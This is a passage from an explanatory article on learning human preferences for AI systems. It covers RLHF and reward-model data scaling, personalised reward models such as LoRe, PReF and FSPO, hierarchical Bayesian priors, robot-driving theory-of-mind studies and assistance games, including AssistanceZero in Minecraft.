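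In the third step, the language model writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from where it started, because the reward model is only an approximation and its errors grow more important as the language model chases higher scores. Researchers measure the drift as KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The best possible result under this penalty has a simple form:

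P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(λ × score)

A larger λ means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a patient one 10%, and the patient answer scores 2 points higher. Training raises the share of patient answers to 45% when λ is 1 and to 86% when λ is 2.

An alternative, best-of-N sampling, saves the compute of further training by leaving the language model unchanged. It generates N answers, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

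Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula above in reverse, so it needs no separate reward model. If training has changed the probabilities of two answers, the formula gives the difference in scores that would justify the change. With λ at 1, doubling the probability of one answer and halving that of another implies a gap of log 4, about 1.39, and so an 80% chance that an annotator prefers the first. Developers can put this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the language model until its probabilities predict the annotators' choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note, however, that developers can evaluate a separate reward model in isolation and use it to train on behaviour that nobody has labelled.

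### How the datasets grew

Early RLHF needed surprisingly few comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 bits of human feedback, equivalent to 900 two-way comparisons. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* describes OpenAI's 2022 use of RLHF on language models, in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed about as well as one more than 100 times its size. According to the RLHF Book, RLHF then enabled ChatGPT's success, though it is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining.

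By 2025 the largest collections held tens of millions of preference pairs, far more than anyone could pay annotators to judge with care. Wang and colleagues built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, by sampling two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small share under a strict protocol. Language models labelled others, guided by similar human-labelled examples, and the team trained a reward model on the results. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for more pairs like those the reward model had got wrong. This process produced about a million pairs. Models processed the remaining tens of millions without further human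 help, mostly by keeping pairs whose existing labels matched the reward model's preferences and relabelling the rest.

### What more data improved

The two projects found that size helps only under some conditions. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the forum votes and tested them on data from elsewhere. Some tests contained deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written ones that were off topic or had a factual error inserted. On these tests, the models made steadily fewer errors as the training data grew, regardless of model size.

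With more data, only the largest model improved on every test that had correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The smallest improved on none, and a model with 7 billion parameters improved on some and got worse on others. On tests of which answer people liked better, more data did not help models of any size.

Answer length is part of the explanation. Early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of votes for the longer answer but only 57% of votes for the shorter one. It had learned the simple rule that longer answers tend to win. With more data, it stayed as accurate on the first group and slowly improved on the second. However, some tests of taste give higher scores to longer answers, so a model that relies less on length can do worse on them.

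After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not improve results. They suspect that the votes conflict with the tests in other ways, since people want different amounts of detail and even disagree about what is useful.

Forum votes are at least real judgements by people who cared about the question. Many public datasets are less reliable, and adding more of them can fail to improve a model. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their collection, they could not improve on their starting model. After curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final version, trained on all 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks,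 compared with 73.8 for that earlier model. When the team reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back, the average rose to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

Human effort mattered more than one might expect from the size of the collection. In a smaller experiment, filtering the pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those who also had written guidelines, a search engine and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. Much of that gain probably came from checking facts and running code, which provide more evidence about which answers are right than about what people like.

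Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how quickly the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks even when the labels are clean. They replaced the human judge with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each smaller model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new requests, and the large model scored the choices. The improvement over an average answer grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line.

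If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of answers improves the best one by less than the previous increase did. The best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the simplified model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, they can do no better than identify the best of those.

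If the improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by 40%. Another 40% increase would take about 63 billion comparisons. The last figure is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but under either curve each further gain requires multiplying the data.

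Aouad and colleagues also found that the amount of data limits how hard developers should optimise a language model. The KL divergence they allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a language model that drifts further starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The curve kept its shape, with a slightly looser fit, even when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. But all the labels came from a single judge with consistent preferences, so the experiment did not test what happens when people disagree.

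Developers can also get more out of each judgement. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares ordinary pairs of answers with pairs in which the winner is the best of 16. A reward model trained on 2,048 best-of-16 pairs was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 ordinary pairs. This fourfold difference fits the amount of information in each choice, since picking one answer out of 16 can convey four bits instead of one. The advantage would be smaller with human annotators, who would have to read all 16 answers, and generating the answers took twice as much computing.

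*ResponseRank* (2025) trains on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which it measures by agreement between annotators. On one benchmark, it matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times, which might also have indicated how sure they were, did not help.

### The average annotator

All these methods combine everyone's judgements into one set of scores. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. In the best-fitting model, a brief answer then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than a detailed one. Best-of-N sampling would give everyone the brief answer, including the 40% who prefer the detailed one. Ten million more comparisons would estimate this gap more precisely, but they wouldn't show which kind of answer a new user prefers.

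Defenders of large datasets can reply that the language model contains much more information about people than the reward model's single score conveys. Its pretraining text came from a vast number of writers with different tastes. To predict the next word from both a terse engineer and a chatty travel writer, it has to represent how they differ. Some researchers therefore describe RLHF as selecting among characters the model can already produce, rather than teaching it new values. If so, serving a particular person would mean finding the right character, which might take only a few examples.

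Some evidence suggests that broad training reduces the need for specific data. Wang and colleagues took two versions of their largest model, one trained on forum votes and one not, and trained each further on three datasets of preferences collected for chatbots. The table shows the scores, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Further training on | Users' chatbot preferences: without → with votes | Mathematics: without → with votes | Programming: without → with votes |
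|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 comparisons | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| About 100,000 comparisons | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| About 800,000 comparisons | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

The forum votes helped most when the later dataset was small. On all three tests, the model trained on votes and 7,000 further comparisons did better than the model trained on 100,000 comparisons and no votes. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the votes may not explain the whole difference. The gains were much larger in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, than in predicting what users liked.

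What people value in an answer seems to carry over between topics. In an earlier test, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model only on votes from the mathematics forum. It predicted users' preferences between chatbot answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on votes from the whole network.

*CDRRM* (2026) reports an even smaller need for data. One language model writes explicit criteria for each comparison, and a second uses them to judge the answers. The second model's performance levelled off after about 3,000 training examples, even with 20,000 available. It presumably learned this fast because it could already interpret the criteria after pretraining and only had to learn how to apply them.

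Even 3,000 examples is 200 times the 15 comparisons that Shenfeld and colleagues asked each volunteer to make. The 7,000 comparisons in the table came from trained annotators who followed shared guidelines and whose judgements were checked for consensus. This process removes much of the personal variation that an assistant would need to learn about a stranger.

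## The case for learning from many people first, then adapting to one

If developers record who made each judgement, the comparisons that train an average reward model can also show how people differ and which tastes tend to go together. Developers then need a newcomer's few answers only to place that person within a known range. They can therefore combine large datasets with Bayesian inference about individuals, using population data as the prior and updating it with the person's own choices.

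This approach requires little extra data. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) needs only several judgements from the same annotator, which developers already have when they give annotators questions in batches.

### Priors from other people's choices

Researchers in marketing and transport have long used hierarchical Bayesian models for this purpose. These models keep the individual weights and the softmax rule of the flight task, but add the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve across the population:

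a person's weights ~ Normal(population average, population covariance)

The covariance describes how much people vary on each feature and which preferences occur together. Fitting the model to many people's choices gives an estimate of the bell curve, which then serves as the prior for a new person.

Suppose travellers would pay £12 on average to save an hour, with a standard deviation of £4. A newcomer's first choices, taken alone, suggest £24, with a standard error of £8. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its variance, so the population's figure counts four times as much as the newcomer's, and the estimate is £14.40. If later choices also suggest £24 and reduce the standard error to £2, the newcomer's figure counts four times as much as the population's, and the estimate rises to £21.60.

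The covariance lets a choice about one feature inform the estimate of another. Suppose that, across the population, the value people put on time correlates at 0.6 with their dislike of changing planes. Evidence that raises a newcomer's estimated value of time by one standard deviation then raises their estimated dislike of changing planes by 0.6 standard deviations, even if they have never chosen between a direct flight and a connection.

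These priors can be very informative. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the travel diaries of about 1,200 Londoners and tested it on 100 others. Without data on any of a person's trips, the model predicted with 71% accuracy whether they had walked, cycled, driven or taken public transport, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding facts such as age and car ownership raised accuracy to 78%. But the model needs data from people who faced a comparable choice, and there is no such data for a new product.

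### Shared scores and personal weights

Chatbot answers do not come with a list of features like price and travel time, so low-rank reward models learn the features from people's comparisons, using an idea from recommendation systems. A film recommender, for example, can use a table of ratings with a row for each person and a column for each film, where most of the cells are blank. If every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, a handful of ratings from one person can be enough to estimate that person's mixture and fill in the rest of their row.

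For a chatbot, the columns would be every possible request paired with every possible answer. Bose and colleagues note that nobody could list them all, so their method, LoRe, trains a neural network to calculate the basic scores for any answer. A person's reward is then a weighted sum of K shared scores:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w_K × score_K

Only the weights differ between people. Suppose there are two shared scores, one for brevity and one for warmth. A curt answer scores 2 for brevity and −1 for warmth, and a patient one scores −1 for brevity and 2 for warmth. For someone with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the curt answer gets a total of 1.4 and the patient one −0.4, so the Bradley–Terry model gives an 86% chance that they pick the curt one. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has a 77% chance of picking the patient one.

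A newcomer needs to make fewer comparisons when the model has fewer weights to learn. LoRe starts from an existing reward model that represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. A separate model for each person would need a weight for each number, while a model that combines eight shared scores needs only eight weights. Suppose each weight can take five values, as in the flight task. Eight weights then have 390,625 possible combinations, and telling them all apart takes at least 19 two-way comparisons. For 4,096 weights, the minimum is 9,511.

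A geometric argument gives the same result without the restriction to five values. Each comparison provides evidence about the weights in only one direction, the difference between the two answers. After 15 comparisons, there is still no evidence about a model with 4,096 weights in at least 4,081 independent directions. With eight weights, 15 varied comparisons can cover every direction, with some left over to average out mistakes.

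Fitting the shared scores is harder because everyone's weights are also unknown, and many combinations of scores and weights fit the data equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave erratic results. Their method, PReF, first factorises the table of raw votes to get a rough solution, then penalises large weights. Once the scores are fixed, finding a newcomer's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution.

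Using more shared scores can describe people in finer detail, but each score adds a weight to estimate from the newcomer's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 answers per person, the benefit levelled off after about six scores.

### From simulated types to real people

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. One network reads a few comparisons from a person and produces a probability distribution over hidden numbers that describe that person. The reward model then uses those numbers, rather than a list of shared scores, when it scores an answer.

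All the users in their experiments were simulated. The language tests had only two to four types of user and at most eight comparisons from each. In one test, half the users cared only about helpfulness and half only about honesty. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two types agreed, so a single pooled reward model had little prospect of doing better than chance. It predicted 47% of the users' choices, while VPL predicted 76%. With four types and a smaller language model, VPL predicted 61% and the pooled model 53%.

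Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated and real people. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two answers a new person preferred.

| Test | New people | Examples from each | Pooled model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (PersonalLLM, most varied users) | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
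| Live chatbot conversations (PRISM) | 643 real users | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The simulated test favours LoRe because each simulated user is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The ten-point gain on PRISM is more impressive because PRISM's participants came from 75 countries and held their own conversations with chatbots, so they may have differed more than annotators judging the same kind of summary.

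More population data reduced LoRe's advantage on the summaries. When each of the 20 annotators used for training supplied 100 comparisons, LoRe led the pooled model by 6.2 points. With 150 comparisons each, the pooled model improved by more than four points and LoRe improved by half a point. This cut LoRe's lead to 2.4 points.

Twenty-eight volunteers tested PReF. After making 15 comparisons each, they preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). In tests with simulated users, a separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as much data from that person to match PReF.

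*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a few of a person's labelled comparisons into a language model's prompt, along with a new request, instead of estimating weights. Training uses meta-learning, treating each user as a separate task. Across many users, the model learns to predict each user's further choices from the examples in the prompt, and so gets better at adapting to someone new. In a test on film and book reviews, simulated users each supplied four or eight examples.

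Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preferences from simulated users, and found that these users had to be varied and consistent. A user whose description does not mention diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers therefore had a language model add details to each description until it determined the user's choices. This reduced the average uncertainty about a choice from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13.

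The trained model did well on up to 1,500 simulated users. In one test, its answers beat those of the original language model 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user from the examples, almost matching the 90.9% for a model given the user's true description. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who labelled some pairs and then judged answers to 11 questions. The participants preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers without personalisation 72% of the time.

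### Successors in 2026

LoRe and PReF each produce a single best estimate of a person's weights, however little evidence there is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* replaces that estimate with a bell curve for each person, weighting the evidence from each comparison by its precision, much as in the £12 example. The system, VRF, then gives more weight to the shared scores whose own bell curves lie closest to the person's.

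VRF also makes less confident predictions when the shared scores disagree. Suppose a person puts equal weight on two scores, where one is 4 points higher for answer A than for answer B and the other is equal for both. The average difference of 2 points would normally imply an 88% chance that the person chooses A, but VRF lowers this to 78% to account for the disagreement. VRF predicted choices more accurately than LoRe, PReF and VPL on the three data sources in the LoRe table, which include both simulated and real people.

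Other work improves the starting point. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns initial weights that need only one or a few small adjustments to fit a new user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses complete preference profiles to learn which preferences go together, so that its system, CAPE, can infer preferences it has not asked about. CAPE's predictions matched users' actual preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions. A model as simple as linear regression was enough to capture the connections between preferences.

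Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) show in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* that a system can also do without population data. In their method, a language model writes rules about a person after a short conversation with them.

### Using a language model as the population

For a new product, nobody has yet made the choices that a hierarchical model needs to learn its prior. Agentic-Priors, a method by Arcanjo and colleagues, instead gets the prior from a language model trained on a great deal of text about how people choose.

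Utility has no natural unit, so asking a language model directly for a utility weight does not work well. The researchers instead ask it about trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. Suppose the model estimates 30 Swiss francs. If each franc of cost lowers utility by 1, then each minute of travel lowers it by 0.5, so a train that takes 40 minutes longer must be 20 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. The method rescales these weights to allow for how much each feature varies between options. It then centres a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on each weight and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights after every choice.

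Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets of real people's choices, with 100 test users from each. Six came from surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh, the London diaries, recorded real trips. The table shows accuracy before the system had seen any of the person's choices. Every method except the uninformed prior received facts about the person, such as age and income.

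| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model predicting directly | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical model fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
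| Beer | 35.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

Agentic-Priors was more accurate than the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are slightly inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the two travel datasets. Guessing would have been right 35% of the time in the Swiss survey and 25% of the time in London. AutoElicit, an earlier method that prompts a language model for the weights themselves, was less accurate than Agentic-Priors on three datasets but more accurate on the Swiss survey.

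The accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior often disappears quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, it was gone after a single observed choice. For Chinese car buyers, it fell to one to three points. It lasted longer for Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, where it was still two to four points after the last choice that every user had made.

Agentic-Priors was up to 18 points more accurate than the language model alone when the model was asked to predict the next choice from the same information and past choices, and it was never significantly less accurate. On four datasets, the language model fell further behind as choices accumulated, which suggests that it learned less from them than Agentic-Priors did with Bayes' rule. To address this kind of weakness, some researchers have trained language models to imitate Bayesian updating.

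Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size to find how many people had to be surveyed before the models outperformed the prior. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, this took between about 6 and 40 people. The lowest figure, for Chinese car buyers, means little because the prior's log-loss there was slightly worse than with no information. It beat the models fitted to the smallest surveys only because those models were badly overconfident. Measured by accuracy, the models needed at most about six people to overtake the prior on every dataset except beer, where they needed about 65. A company that can survey a few dozen customers should therefore usually do so.

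Most of the value came from the language model's information about the type of choice. Facts about the individual raised accuracy by 15 points for London trips, where it helps to know whether someone has a car or a free bus pass. But adding the customer's age, gender and income lowered accuracy by about three points for credit cards.

The language model's uncertainty estimates were also poor. In the Swiss survey, the researchers had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from new choices as fast as it did with the fixed standard deviation. But the fixed standard deviation treats all preferences as unrelated. When the researchers kept the language model's averages but took the covariance from the hierarchical model, learning sped up on every dataset except the Swiss one. After the last observed choice, this hybrid was within about a point of the full hierarchical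 model on four datasets. So a language model can supply a usable guess about the average person, but data from real people still help show which preferences go together.

### People unlike the population

A hierarchical prior mainly slows down learning about someone unlike the population. The estimate for the traveller whose choices pointed to £24 an hour started close to everyone else's, but further choices corrected it.

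Low-rank models can fail to capture a user's preference no matter how many comparisons that user provides. Suppose a blind user listens to answers through a screen reader and dislikes tables. If nobody in the training data cared about tables, the shared scores may not include one that measures them, and then no set of weights can express the preference. The developer would have to change the shared scores. LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights, so if a user dislikes what a score rewards, the model can only give that score zero weight, unless another score rewards the opposite. PReF allows negative weights.

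The obvious response is to train on more people. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF's shared scores kept improving with more data. Singh and colleagues compare their approach to training robots in many randomised simulations, so that the real world falls within the range the robots have practised on. Broad training helps with people who fall between the training users, though not perfectly, and people outside that range are harder to adapt to. With eight examples, FSPO's win rate on reviews was 80.4% for the types of user it had trained on and 73.6% for types in between.

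Estimating uncertainty may not reveal the problem either. VRF's formula for combining comparisons narrows a person's bell curve with every answer, even if the answers conflict. The system could therefore become more certain about someone whose main preference it cannot represent.

Even so, for most chatbots this approach should be compared with a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, which serves unusual people worse. Poddar and colleagues point out that such a model can fail to reflect a minority's strong preference when the majority weakly prefers the opposite.

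### Evidence from simulated users

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users, often with another language model judging the results. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalisation with conversations from 50 real chatbot users. Human annotators decided which facts about each user were relevant to a request. Five language models then wrote answers using those facts, and the annotators rated 54.6% of these answers as no better than generic ones.

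All the language models acting as judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did, and the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ones. Several of the models preferred answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the human annotators showed almost no such preference.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. When *APM* (2026) asked a language model to rate how well answers were personalised, the rater scored a larger model 16% to 30% higher than a smaller one, although neither had any information about the user. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), people recognised 94.4% of the answers that failed to use relevant personal information, and the strongest reported model recognised 63.9%.

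Zhang and colleagues did not directly test LoRe or PReF. They gave their models written facts about a user, whereas LoRe and PReF learn weights from the user's choices. Their annotators also judged answers on behalf of strangers and agreed with one another only moderately. The person who had the conversation might have rated the answers differently.

Tests with real users give some support to training on simulated ones. PReF and FSPO were both trained this way, and each won about two-thirds of comparisons when people judged responses written for them. Both had won more often with simulated users. PReF won 83% of comparisons after ten answers from a simulated user and 85% after 20, but 67% after 15 answers from a real one. FSPO's win rate fell from at least 82.6% with simulated users to 68% with real ones. The tests are not identical, but a drop of about 15 points in both suggests that results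 from simulated users are too optimistic.

Some of the remaining advantage may not come from personalisation. In Singh and colleagues' simulated test, a model given ordinary preference training, with no information about the individual, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. The human study did not include a model trained this way, so participants may have preferred FSPO's answers partly because they were better for everyone. PReF's study has a similar gap, since volunteers compared personalised answers only with GPT-4o's defaults. Showing each participant an answer tailored to somebody else would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of generally better answers.

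## Experiments that compare the approaches on robots and games

Studies of chatbots seldom compare how much data a model of the mind and a plain neural network need for the same task. Robotics researchers have made this comparison, mostly with simulated people. A simulated person is a poor substitute for a real one, but the researchers know exactly what its goals are and how it decides, so they can also test what happens when a robot's assumptions about it are wrong.

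### Merging in front of another driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a driving task on a three-lane road. A robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of a simulated human driver in the middle or left lane. Farther down the road, two trucks block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It can let the driver pass and merge behind, or it can merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot loses less time, but the robot has to predict how the driver will respond to the merge before making it.

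The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver plans five steps ahead and cares about five things: keeping away from other cars, staying in the middle of a lane, making progress, avoiding harsh acceleration and turning, and staying on the road. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weight of each from recorded driving. It then predicts the driver's response to a manoeuvre by computing the best response for a driver with those weights.

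The black-box learner is a small neural network that predicts the driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, without assuming that the driver wants anything. Both learners pass their predictions to the same kind of planner, which chooses the robot's route. A model-free learner makes no predictions about the driver. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to try manoeuvres and favour those that earn more reward.

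The theory-of-mind and black-box learners both started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. With no further data, the theory-of-mind robot could merge in front of the driver. It modeled the driver as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a car that pulled in. The black-box network had no examples of the driver reacting to another car. It predicted that the driver would not slow down, so the robot waited.

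More data helped the black-box learner only if the data showed drivers yielding. Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed improved the theory-of-mind learner but not the black-box one. Letting the black-box robot learn from its own drives did not help either. It predicted that the driver would not yield, so it never tried to merge in front and never collected data on a driver yielding.

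Swamy and colleagues then gave the black-box learner "idealised" exploration, which added examples of the best possible manoeuvres with this particular driver. With these examples and about ten times as much data, it came close to the theory-of-mind learner's reward, although on average it still let the driver pass first. PPO used several orders of magnitude more data and still fell far short.

These ratios are for the best case. The simulated driver cared about exactly the five things in the theory-of-mind model and planned exactly as the model assumed, even knowing the robot's plan in advance. PPO also had to learn how cars move, while the other two learners were given this information from the start. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory-of-mind robot could also have got stuck behind the driver with a different starting point and recordings in which the driver never reacted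 to another car.

### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways without adjusting the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions to match. One driver had blind spots, one planned a single step ahead instead of five, and one could accelerate and turn only half as hard. Another drove slowly and stopped whenever a car came within two car lengths behind it. The most hostile driver tried to stay in front of the robot instead of keeping away from it.

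The theory-of-mind learner did better at first with all of these drivers. With more data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but never surpassed it. This is surprising, because a learner with a wrong model should eventually stop improving while a flexible one keeps improving.

Part of the explanation is luck. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead, which made it too cautious about manoeuvres whose benefits come later. With the hostile driver, the theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, which made merging in front look worthwhile. An accurate prediction would have made merging look like a mistake over those few steps, but merging brought more reward over the whole drive. Some of the other changes made the driver slower, so merging was easy from the start.

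A robot's reward is therefore an unreliable measure of how well it understands a person. The same errors could lead the planner to choose poor actions in another task. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box learners will usually perform better in the end if they have enough data of the right kind.

The researchers also took the models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. This test is closer to what an assistant faces with a new user. The theory-of-mind model generally did better than the black-box network, including with the hostile driver and the one with blind spots. It earned more reward with the slower drivers than with the original. The black-box network predicted the slower drivers poorly because the situations no longer resembled its training data. Both models maintained their performance with two drivers who behaved much like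 the original.

### Two versions of the driving study

In the paper's first version, released under the same title in January 2019, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues came to a different conclusion about large amounts of data. They used a different task, in which the robot starts behind the driver and does best by pressing the driver to make room.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
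| Robot's task | Get past a driver ahead | Merge in front of a driver behind |
| Extra data the black-box learner needed | About 100 times | About 10 times |
| What that data had to include | The robot's own drives | The robot's own drives plus examples of the best manoeuvre |
| Altered drivers with whom the black-box learner overtook theory of mind | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Better at transferring to altered drivers | Theory of mind | Theory of mind, in most cases |

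With the driver who planned one step ahead, the theory-of-mind learner in the first version settled on changing lanes after about 250 samples, when the black-box learner was still hitting the other car. The black-box learner began to outperform it at 500 samples and was far better by about 1,000, having learned that it could push past without fully changing lanes. With a driver who had a different sense of safe distance, the black-box learner needed 900 samples to outperform the theory-of-mind learner. With the panicking driver, the theory-of-mind robot barely got around the stopped car, while the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed.

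Swamy and colleagues say they replaced the task because, when a robot comes up from behind, most wrong predictions have the driver moving out of the way and so still lead to the right plan. The new task makes the robot's influence on the driver matter more, but it also favours a learner that already expects people to avoid collisions. Exploring was probably easier for the black-box robot in the first task because almost anything it did would provoke a reaction.

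Both versions report that theory of mind needs less data and transfers better when its assumptions are roughly right. They differ on what happens when data is plentiful, which matters less for an assistant working with someone new.

### Assistance games

The robot car pursued its own reward, with the driver as an obstacle, but an assistant has to pursue the reward of the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same environment, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the human knows at the start, though both players know how likely each possible goal is.

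Sharing the reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. It also keeps the robot from adopting the person's preferences as its own. A robot that sees someone making coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

The paper illustrates teaching with a small office-supplies business. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

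Suppose θ is 0.49. A human thinking only of their own output would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.02 less, but a robot that expects to be taught concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

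Making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. The two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. The human's best strategy is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the same action that θ is exactly 0.5. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, how the robot should update its beliefs depends on the human's whole strategy as well as on the action it sees.

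Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from those that simply earned the most reward, much as Ho and colleagues found with real people's paths. It learned best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not signal which was right.

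Solving an assistance game takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the goal, and its own actions affect what it will learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced this computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human behave rationally. Even so, earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

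### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a small version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the player sees the blueprint of a house. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

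The player has about 20,000 possible actions. If all the goals were equally likely, no assistant could be sure which house the player wanted until the player had made more than 90 moves, by the counting argument used earlier for flights. The assistant can help much sooner because houses have regular structures. It can dig out a foundation once the player has marked the outline, or finish a roof after seeing how it begins.

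AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning, but an assistant has to predict the player's goal and next actions, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both from the moves so far. It uses those predictions to search for helpful actions and trains the network to choose similar actions without the search.

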